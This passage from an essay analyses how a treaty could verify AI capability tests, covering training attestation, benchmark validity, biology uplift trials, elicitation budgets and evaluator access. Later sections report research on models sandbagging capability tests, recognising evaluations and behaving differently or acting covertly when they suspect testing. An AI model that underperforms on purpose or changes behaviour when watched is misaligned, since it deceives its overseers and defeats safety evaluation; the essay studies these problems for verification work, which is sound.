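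B can also trace the hash back through training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that a developer commit to the training data, the model's design and its starting weights before training begins. At every step the developer publishes further hashes, which form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model. An auditor picks steps at random, and the developer must prove that the committed procedure produced the committed results.

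But A could invent the entire chain, since all the hashes come from A. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an independent witness, ideally a device owned by the auditor that records the traffic between machines during training. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They list thirteen open problems and consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, both increasingly important at the frontier.

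Fine-tuning breaks the link because it changes the weights, and so their hash. The new hash doesn't show whether the change fixed a spelling habit or taught the model virology. A and B could require a new test after every change, which is safe but burdensome for a developer that updates its models constantly. Or A could prove that the new weights came from the tested ones by a declared procedure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system, VeriLoRA, that does this for a single step of a lightweight kind of fine-tuning, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. But this proof shows only where the new model came from, so A and B would still need a rule for how much more training is allowed before the old score of 41 no longer applies.

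Conversely, a model can become more capable while its hash stays the same, for example if A gives it better tools or a better prompt. Song's commitment covers the hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule as well as the weights, and a treaty could extend it to the tools.

### Models that A never declares

A chain of hashes cannot reveal an undeclared model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if secure chips are scarce, states could reserve them for testing finished models, but says that developers could still train other models on ordinary chips or in secret facilities. Scher and Thiergart add that a state could disguise training as the everyday running of models.

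B therefore needs evidence about A's chips and staff as well as its models. Baker and colleagues propose that A declare its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. Verifiers could then rerun samples of the declared work and compare the total amount declared with the activity indicated by power meters and other sensors. If the declared work explains only 70% of that activity, A would have to account for the rest. These checks can't reveal a data centre that B doesn't know about. To find one, Baker and colleagues suggest chip inspections, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

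Baker and colleagues point out that a state that intends to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose B has a 99% chance of detecting a faked test but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A would build the hidden data centre, and better proofs about the test would hardly improve B's chance of catching it.

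Their scheme also covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Fine-tuning can take far less. A could copy the model that scored 41, train it further on biology with a few hundred chips, too few for the scheme to cover, and raise its score past the trigger. Scher and Thiergart warn that even data centres of that size may be hard to exempt from monitoring.

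## From a test score to a dangerous capability

Suppose that A's score of 41 comes with a flawless attestation and that B has traced the model's hash back to a declared training run. B still has to get from that number to the finding the treaty depends on, which is that the model can't give a novice substantial help towards making a biological weapon. This takes three inferences:

1. From the score to skill on the tasks. The model scored 41 because it can do about 41% of tasks like these, and not because of something irrelevant, such as how it formats its answers.
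2. From skill to real-world performance. A model with that much skill would be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.
3. From performance to added risk. The help it could give is too small to raise the chance of an attack by more than A and B agreed to tolerate.

Psychologists have long had to test things they can't observe directly, and they have names for what can go wrong here. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct validity" as an umbrella term for several narrower kinds of validity. For simplicity, this section instead ties each term to one inference. The first inference needs construct validity, which means that the score reflects the intended skill and little else. The second needs coverage (psychologists say content validity), which means that the tasks represent all the important parts of the real activity, and predictive validity, which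 means that scores predict what happens outside the test. The third depends on threshold setting, the choice of the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

### From the score to the skill

Published benchmarks often give weak support even to the first inference. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These academic benchmarks cover subjects such as reasoning and programming and were not written for a treaty. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately. Still, people who write tests of dangerous capabilities mostly come from this field and may well follow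 the same practices.

Some of these flaws make a model look weaker than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a specific format, and a correct answer in the wrong format gets no credit. The model in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave test lost several points this way. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. Other flaws make a model look stronger than it is. About 38% of the benchmarks reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the questions were in the model's training data.

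Chance also affects the score. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks A and B could have written, a score of 41 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That whole range is below the trigger of 60, but the range around a score of 55 would not be. A and B could require the whole range to be below the trigger, in which case A would have to halt at any score above about 50. With 1,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 3 points, and A could score up to 56 without halting.

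The two states also have to decide what counts as completing a task, since a model may succeed on one try and fail on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model got all four variants right, and scored 100% when one right answer was enough. Across all 18 models, the gap between the strictest and the most lenient count ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

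Kelly and colleagues want developers to measure consistency, because a business can't automate a task that the model fails one time in ten. For a danger threshold, single-try success matters more, and even that is often too strict, because someone trying to build a weapon can ask the model again. If a model has an even chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in four tries about 94% of the time and on all four about 6% of the time. This model would appear nearly incapable under a threshold that required consistent success.

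Retrying helps only a user who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A novice who learns of a mistake after a week of laboratory work can't retry quickly, so the single-try rate is a fair measure for them. A trained biologist might spot the one good answer among four. The threat model should therefore determine the scoring rule, and waiting until the model succeeds every time doesn't make sense in either case.

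### From the skill to a person in a laboratory

Exam-style tests are cheap and easy to seal in an enclave, but they leave out much of the real activity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. Many also drew on convenient material, which can skew the result. For example, questions borrowed from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators will use only easy numbers, so the score will be weak evidence of how a model handles harder ones.

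Biology tests have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, partly because existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Real laboratory work also produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The new tasks test more of an AI agent's ability to interpret such data, but they don't involve a person doing anything by hand.

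Better coverage makes a test more likely to predict real performance, but only a comparison with real performance can confirm that it does. Biology offers an unusually direct comparison. The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions that experts wrote about practical problems in virology. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This raised the worry that o3 could give novices expert-level help.

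Novices do seem to benefit a great deal from AI on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of these tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with such a background did the tasks that needed programming. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Researchers call this kind of improvement "uplift".

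A trial in a physical laboratory turned out very differently. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five hands-on tasks that modelled stages of a longer procedure. They had a full laboratory but no protocols and no instruction beyond safety and basic AI training. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

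The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed them, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models but poor evidence against a moderate one. Successes were rarer than Hong and colleagues had planned for (rates of about 19% and 40%), so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers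 tracked.

A and B could therefore have reached opposite findings about the same models, depending on which trigger the treaty used. A would have had to stop in early 2025 if the trigger had been a score better than most virologists', but could have carried on if it had been a large, statistically significant rise in what novices achieve in a laboratory. Both triggers sound like reasonable definitions of "substantial help to a novice".

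Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A third, popular explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

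A reanalysis from November 2026 weakens the case for tacit knowledge. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report on a review of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models by researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original count credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, including some who had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so it looked as if most had failed at the bench. However, only 29 had gone on to use an approach that could have worked, and the 12 who succeeded are about 41% of that group.

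The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but no one has run one yet. A and B can't establish predictive validity just once, because the link between benchmark scores and laboratory performance was weak for one generation of models and may be considerably stronger for the next.

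Both trials also involved novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A treaty that defines the danger in terms of novices would need separate evidence about them.

A treaty uses the test mainly to let training continue, so it also matters what a low score shows. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a low score is reassuring only if success on the test is necessary for causing the harm, meaning that any model that fails the test tasks must also fail at the dangerous task. The laboratory trial bears on whether success on the test is sufficient, and its results suggest that in mid-2025 it was not. B wants to know whether a model scoring 41 could still help somebody cause harm by a route that the tasks don't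 cover. The trial can't answer that, because it used models that already did well on biology benchmarks.

### From performance to a threshold

No experiment can measure how much novice success in a laboratory adds to the risk of an attack, so the evidence for the third inference is expert judgement. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median estimate across all 77 was a 0.3% chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or cost at least $1 trillion.

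Respondents then imagined a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. With this five-fold difference in performance, the median risk estimate slightly more than doubled, to 0.7%. When respondents imagined that 50% of participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

These figures are probably the best available, but they are a weak basis for a treaty. A quarter of the respondents put the original risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold spread. The same people had predicted the result of the real trial, and their median forecast for the AI group was 27%, about five times too high, with virologists the furthest off. Estimates came closer together after respondents learned the result and saw one another's forecasts, and the median for those who answered again fell from 0.3%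 to 0.2%. This suggests that more trials would narrow the disagreement, though people who have seen each other's answers may also converge for social reasons.

Even with perfect forecasts, A and B would still have to decide whether to halt the model. Suppose they agree that it raises the annual risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. If an outbreak would kill exactly 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points means 400 more expected deaths a year. They can't use virology or statistics to decide whether that justifies halting a model that might also speed up vaccine research. The two states may well disagree, particularly if one is ahead and has more to lose by stopping.

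A and B then have to work backwards from the rise in risk they will tolerate to the amount of novice uplift that would produce it, and from that uplift to the corresponding test score. Parry and colleagues' survey offers a rough guide to the first conversion. The second would require laboratory trials of several models with a range of scores, but the only large trial so far pooled several models in one group. Their trigger of 60 is therefore a guess. A somewhat arbitrary threshold can still be useful, as speed limits are, but the relation between speed and harm is better understood than the relation between test scores and harm.

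### When a test runs out of range

A test can distinguish two models only if some of its tasks are hard for one and feasible for the other. When almost every model passes, the benchmark is saturated and further progress doesn't show up in the score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, all of the top five models reach 100% on the most lenient count.

New tests may not stay useful for long either. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. In the results they published in November, the best models answered nearly all of the questions correctly on a single try. The filter was lenient, because one mistake by the weakest model was enough to keep a question. Even so, such a test might saturate in less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty.

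A test can also be so hard that nearly everyone fails. This happened in the laboratory trial, where about 94% of participants didn't finish the core tasks, whichever group they were in. Hong and colleagues got more information by tracking progress through individual steps. A treaty test could also give credit for partial success.

A test with a trigger of 60 works best with many tasks that a model near the trigger might either pass or fail. Tasks that every modern model can do raise every model's score by the same amount, and impossible tasks add nothing. Saturation does not matter much for a single trigger, because a model that scores 98 has clearly passed 60. It becomes a problem if A and B also want a higher trigger, such as one at which A must delete the model instead of only pausing its training. They would then need harder tasks, and would have to show that those tasks, too, predict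 something in the real world.

Human trials saturate less easily, but they are slow. Participants in the trial finished in August 2025, Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and the reanalysis appeared that November. By then, the models it covered were well out of date. If A must wait for such a trial before each new stage of training, the trigger works much like a pause. Otherwise, B is relying on a quick test whose link to the trial results was measured on older models.

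### How much a weak test can tell B

All of this affects how much B should change its mind when A reports a score below the trigger. In an example with invented numbers, B thinks before the test that there is a 20% chance that A's model has the dangerous capability. The test catches 80% of capable models and correctly clears 95% of the others, and A's result is "below threshold".

Of 1,000 models like A's, 200 would be capable. The test would miss 40 of these and clear 760 of the 800 harmless models. So 800 models would score below the threshold, 40 of them capable, and B's estimate falls from 20% to 5%.

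That assumes B is certain that the test was run honestly. Now suppose there is no attestation and B sees a 30% risk that A made up a "below threshold" result, whatever its model can do. Of the 200 capable models, A fakes the result for 60 and the test misses 28 of the other 140, so 88 are reported as below the threshold. Of the 800 harmless models, A fakes the result for 240 and the test clears 532 of the other 560, so 772 are reported as below the threshold. B's estimate of the chance that A's model is capable is then 88 out of 860, or about 10%.

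Finally, suppose the test is attested but catches only 30% of capable models. Perhaps its tasks leave out an important route to the weapon, or the testers fail to draw out what the models can do, or the models are sandbagging. The test misses 140 of the 200 capable models and still clears 760 harmless ones, so B's estimate is 140 out of 900, or about 16%.

| Share of capable models caught | Risk of a faked result | Chance the model is capable after "below threshold" |
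|---|---|---|
| 80% | None (attested) | 5% |
| 80% | 30% | About 10% |
| 30% | None (attested) | About 16% |
| 30% | 30% | About 17% |

B learns more from the good test that A might have faked than from the poor one that A certainly ran. An authentic "below threshold" from the poor test is weak evidence that the model is safe, since 70% of dangerous models would get the same result. Attestation halves B's remaining doubt when the test is good, but barely reduces it when the test is poor. With these numbers, the poor attested test would be more informative only if the risk of faking were above about 65%.

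The comparison depends on how B expects A to behave. A has most reason to fake a result when its model is capable. If B believes that A would always fake the result of a capable model and otherwise report honestly, all 200 capable models come out below the threshold, along with the 760 harmless ones. B's estimate is then about 21%, so B learns nothing useful from the unattested test, however good the tasks are. B needs attestation against such a rival, but even then the poor attested test only lowers B's estimate from 20% to 16%.

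This also matters to A. Both tests wrongly flag 40 of the 800 harmless models. The good test also flags 160 capable models, so a result above the threshold is right 80% of the time. The poor test flags only 60 capable models, so 40% of the resulting halts would be unnecessary.

The calculation treats the 80% and 30% figures as known, but they would be very hard to measure for a real test. Medical researchers can check a new blood test on patients with a confirmed disease. To measure how many capable models a test catches, scientists would likewise need models they know are capable, but ideally nobody would have built any. A and B would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the test tracks the results of human trials, and should probably use ranges instead of single figures.

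### Declaring a test's assumptions

B can't look up a test's error rates, so it needs to know what A is assuming. Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For a model that already exists, they name three main assumptions: the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and the evaluators have adequately drawn out the model's abilities.

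A test meant to warn about future models, such as one that triggers a halt to training, relies on further assumptions. Developers look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the dangerous ability can't appear without the precursors, and if enough training separates the two for a test to fall in between. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously. A might test its model every month and find it harmless each time, until the model acquires both the precursor and the dangerous ability between two tests.

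Under their proposal, outside experts would review the developer's reasons, and the developer would publish them unless doing so might give malicious people ideas. The developer would have to stop developing a high-risk system if a test revealed unacceptable danger, or if the assumptions behind a reassuring test were not very likely to be true. They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about misuse by people, given enough expert knowledge. They see no clear way at present to justify the assumptions about AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative, because such systems might find methods no human would think of.

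This puts the burden of proof on A, as B would want, since a low score on a doubtful test no longer lets A continue. But the rule is very demanding. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict version might stop frontier training immediately, whatever the scores. Some people would welcome that, but A and B chose a capability trigger because they wanted to continue until there was evidence of danger. A weaker version would have A declare each assumption, the evidence for it, and an estimate of how often the test misses capable models. B could then redo a calculation like the one above with its own numbers, and would at least know which assumption to challenge.

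*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out less demanding duties. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The document is non-binding guidance for outside evaluators who use existing, automatically graded tests.

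It asks evaluators to decide why they are testing before they begin, to define precisely what they want to measure, and to acknowledge what the definition leaves out. They should give reasons for their choice of tasks and scoring, connect these to real-world uses, and compare the test with similar ones. They should also check whether the test is too easy, too hard or saturated for the models in question. When they adjust prompts and settings to improve performance, they should use different questions from those that produce the final score. If an AI model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

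Several of its recommendations would transfer directly to a treaty. Evaluators should report uncertainty and choose statistics that suit the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical use and worst-case figures for risk. The document also recommends, as best practice, writing down and approving the experiments, and even drafting reports of the results, before gaining access to the model. If A and B did this, neither could reinterpret the test after seeing the score.

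The guidance does not cover designing a new test, running a human uplift study or interpreting the results. For uplift studies, it refers evaluators to separate suggestions from RAND. It would therefore give A and B a good deal of help with inferring a skill from a score and some help with choosing relevant tasks, but no method for deciding how much skill should trigger a halt.

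## Why a low score does not show that a capability is absent

When A's model completes 41 of the 100 tasks, B learns that the model can do those 41 with the test's prompts and tools. B learns much less from the 59 failures, even though A's permission to continue training depends on them. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of computing time, needed a tool that the test didn't offer, refused to answer, or failed on purpose.

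Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do, and a better prompt or further training could turn a failure into a success. In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one kind in a benchmark. After other researchers built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A model can also learn skills from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might succeed with a good manual.

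The best reply is that B needs an upper bound only on what a novice can get out of the model, which is much easier to establish than an upper bound on the model's capabilities. If expert testers with more money, better tools and a version of the model that never refuses can't get useful help with a weapon, a novice almost certainly can't either. Barnett and Thiergart largely concede this, writing that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the abilities that people can elicit, and that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs.

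This is a good reply for a trigger about novices, but it has limits. If someone steals or publishes the weights, attackers can also fine-tune the model, and they have years to experiment, while testers may have had only weeks. Testers may not outperform a hostile state, whose abilities are secret. The reply also doesn't cover AI systems that act on their own initiative. Finally, it depends on testers making the effort to draw out a model's capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 overlooked important threats or drew out too little capability.

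### How much effort changes a score

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra compute can improve models' performance. The researchers, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), gave six frontier models released between May 2025 and March 2026 more tokens per task than testers usually allow, and let them revise and resubmit their answers many times.

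| Benchmark | Usual and larger budget (tokens per task) | Average gain from the larger budget | Average gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
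| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The averages combine models with very different results, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 tasks. Still, a state that reported only the usual score could understate its model's capability by ten points or more.

The small gains also suggest a practical answer to Barnett and Thiergart, which is that testers could keep increasing the budget until the score stops rising. But a score that has stopped rising with one kind of effort may still rise with another. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget, yet the same models gained 14 points from resubmitting. Part of that gain would be useless to a novice, because McFadyen and colleagues credit each run with its best answer, which a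 novice may not recognise. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they weren't.

Computing time seems to matter especially for cyberattacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed low budget would understate the capability of each new generation by more than the last.

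In separate cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Suppose A's model follows this pattern and scores 38 at 5 million tokens per task and 41 at 10 million. At three points per doubling, it would reach the trigger of 60 at about 800 million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so each task would cost between about $6,400 and $32,000. That is too much for most novices but affordable for a small organisation. The real curve might flatten long before that point, but B can't tell whether it does from a score of 41.

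Safeguards can lower a score without changing the weights. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because of cyber safeguards, although the tasks weren't about cyberattacks. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when a safeguard on the earlier Fable 5 flagged a prompt, most evaluators got an outright refusal and could either count it as a failure or pass the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one Anthropic product, the older model took over automatically, and only a separate log recorded the switch. B therefore couldn't tell from a hash of the weights whether a low score came from the model, its safeguards or a substitute.

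### Fixing the effort in the agreement

A and B therefore have to include the elicitation effort in the test specification. The specification should cover the prompts, any feedback between attempts, any fine-tuning, and which safeguards are switched off, as well as the tools, attempts and computing time. If they leave these choices to A, it can pass by looking for a budget at which its model scores 41, running the official test at that budget, and sending B a genuine attestation.

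Fixing the effort too low is arguably worse, because then even an honest A produces misleading scores under a rule that B accepted. The effort can also be too high. If the test tells the model after every attempt whether its answer was right, A might have to halt because of help that no novice could get.

The obvious standard for elicitation is the effort that attackers in the threat model could make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a similar criterion to grade companies' safety policies. It gave 75% to a policy that tied elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, and noted that the policy didn't specify those resources. A and B would need to agree on numbers and revise them as tokens become cheaper.

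A and B could also agree on a stopping rule. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when a score is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. A's hypothetical model gained three points in its last doubling, or about ten points per tenfold increase, so the test would have to continue under such a rule. AISI is working on something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". No stopping rule can account for a technique that nobody has tried, so they would probably also want a safety margin, such as a trigger of 50 instead of 60.

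### Underperformance by the developer's design or the model's choice

More effort usually helps when the elicitation is merely poor. With sandbagging, the developer or the model is working against the testers.

If A arranges the underperformance, it is violating the treaty. Some of its staff know, so B might find out from a spy or a whistleblower. If the model underperforms without A's instruction, A is as badly misled as B and has its own reasons to help find the problem. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could also unintentionally leave a model that hides what it knows. B would struggle to tell these cases apart, and A could blame the model for sandbagging that A had arranged.

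Keeping the tasks secret from A helps somewhat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that a developer who knew the tasks could train its model to underperform on them, and gives this as a reason to conceal a test. Secrecy gives less protection if the model underperforms across a whole subject. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Van der Weij and colleagues showed that frontier models can underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance.

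Taylor and colleagues ran a blind exercise to see whether skilled testers could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

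Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct example from the test in question, every sandbagging model performed at its full level. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is less of a problem for a treaty, because B mainly wants the true score and doesn't need to know why the first one was low. A and B could make such fine-tuning a standard step and count the higher score. A might object that the example had taught its model something new, but one example can't teach very much, and an attacker who could fine-tune the model would get the same benefit.

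It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this result. Taylor and colleagues studied one team of testers and ten models, including those from a trial round. They warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to restore than models built to sandbag for an exercise. The method also requires correct examples. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have none for abilities that no human has, and that examples for biological weapons would themselves be hazardous.

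### Models that recognise a test

To underperform only on tests, a model has to recognise them, and current models are fairly good at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Even these scores depended on elicitation, since a fixed set of questions understated a model's ability by up to 8 points compared with questions chosen for that model. A and B should probably assume that a strong model will recognise 100 biology tasks in a row as a test.

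Researchers agree less about how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's internal readings linked test awareness to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

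Other evidence suggests the effect is small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

Most of this research concerns how well models behave, whereas A and B want to know what a model can do. A model that cheats less when it suspects a test isn't necessarily hiding its knowledge of virology. However, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that models including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have strategically underperformed on capability tests. Taylor and colleagues thought in late 2025 that current models were unlikely to escape even basic monitoring if they did this. For a trigger about biology, weak elicitation is probably still a bigger source of error than deliberate underperformance,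 though this could change as models improve.

A treaty would also need to settle in advance what happens when testers withhold a verdict because the model seems to recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason. If B's testers did the same, A would want to continue training and B would want A to stop. Treating the missing verdict as a pass would reward A for building a model that spots tests, but treating it as a trigger would let B's testers halt A's training by declaring themselves unsure.

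### What deeper access would add

Testers could resolve some of these doubts if they could do more than send prompts and read answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts, which are access to the model, information about it, and time. It sorts access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. White-box access includes activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer) and gradients (how a small change to each weight would affect the output).

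| Level | What B's testers could do | What B would gain | What A would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model, ideally a version without refusals, and read its reasoning | A way to tell refusal from inability | B could use the unguarded model for its own attacks |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model and see the probabilities it gives to possible answers | Access to suppressed skills, and less noisy scores | B could infer the model's size and parts of its design |
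| White-box | Read and alter activations, and compute gradients | Signs of test recognition, and abilities that prompts miss | B might reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights |

Information helps testers interpret what they find. If A disclosed its own test results and the tools its staff use, B could check whether the model performs better for A than in the official test. Testers also need weeks to build new tests and rerun failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only a week. They also write that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

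Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need white-box access because they can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal test awareness. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. In another experiment, researchers deleted o3's remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't examine a model's internal activity or edit its reasoning. Apollo Research also proposes giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, which would be a sensible default for a treaty.

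Apollo Research tests models for a living, so it would benefit from this access, and its argument is about AI systems escaping human control, not biology. The results for sandbagging are less favourable to white-box methods. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, readings of the models' internals correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also produced false alarms, and the testers found them hard to trust. Fine-tuning, which requires only grey-box access, helped more. If B can bargain for only one thing beyond prompts, it should probably ask for fine-tuning.

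A would resist all of this. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the risks with non-disclosure agreements, vetted staff, temporary accounts and supervised rooms. These work best when an evaluator has a reputation to protect and can be sued, but B is a rival state, and anything it learned about A's model could help it build its own. Governments already restrict who may send prompts to a model, and a government that worries about that is unlikely to want a rival to compute the model's gradients. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. paddo writes that Fable 5 returned in July.

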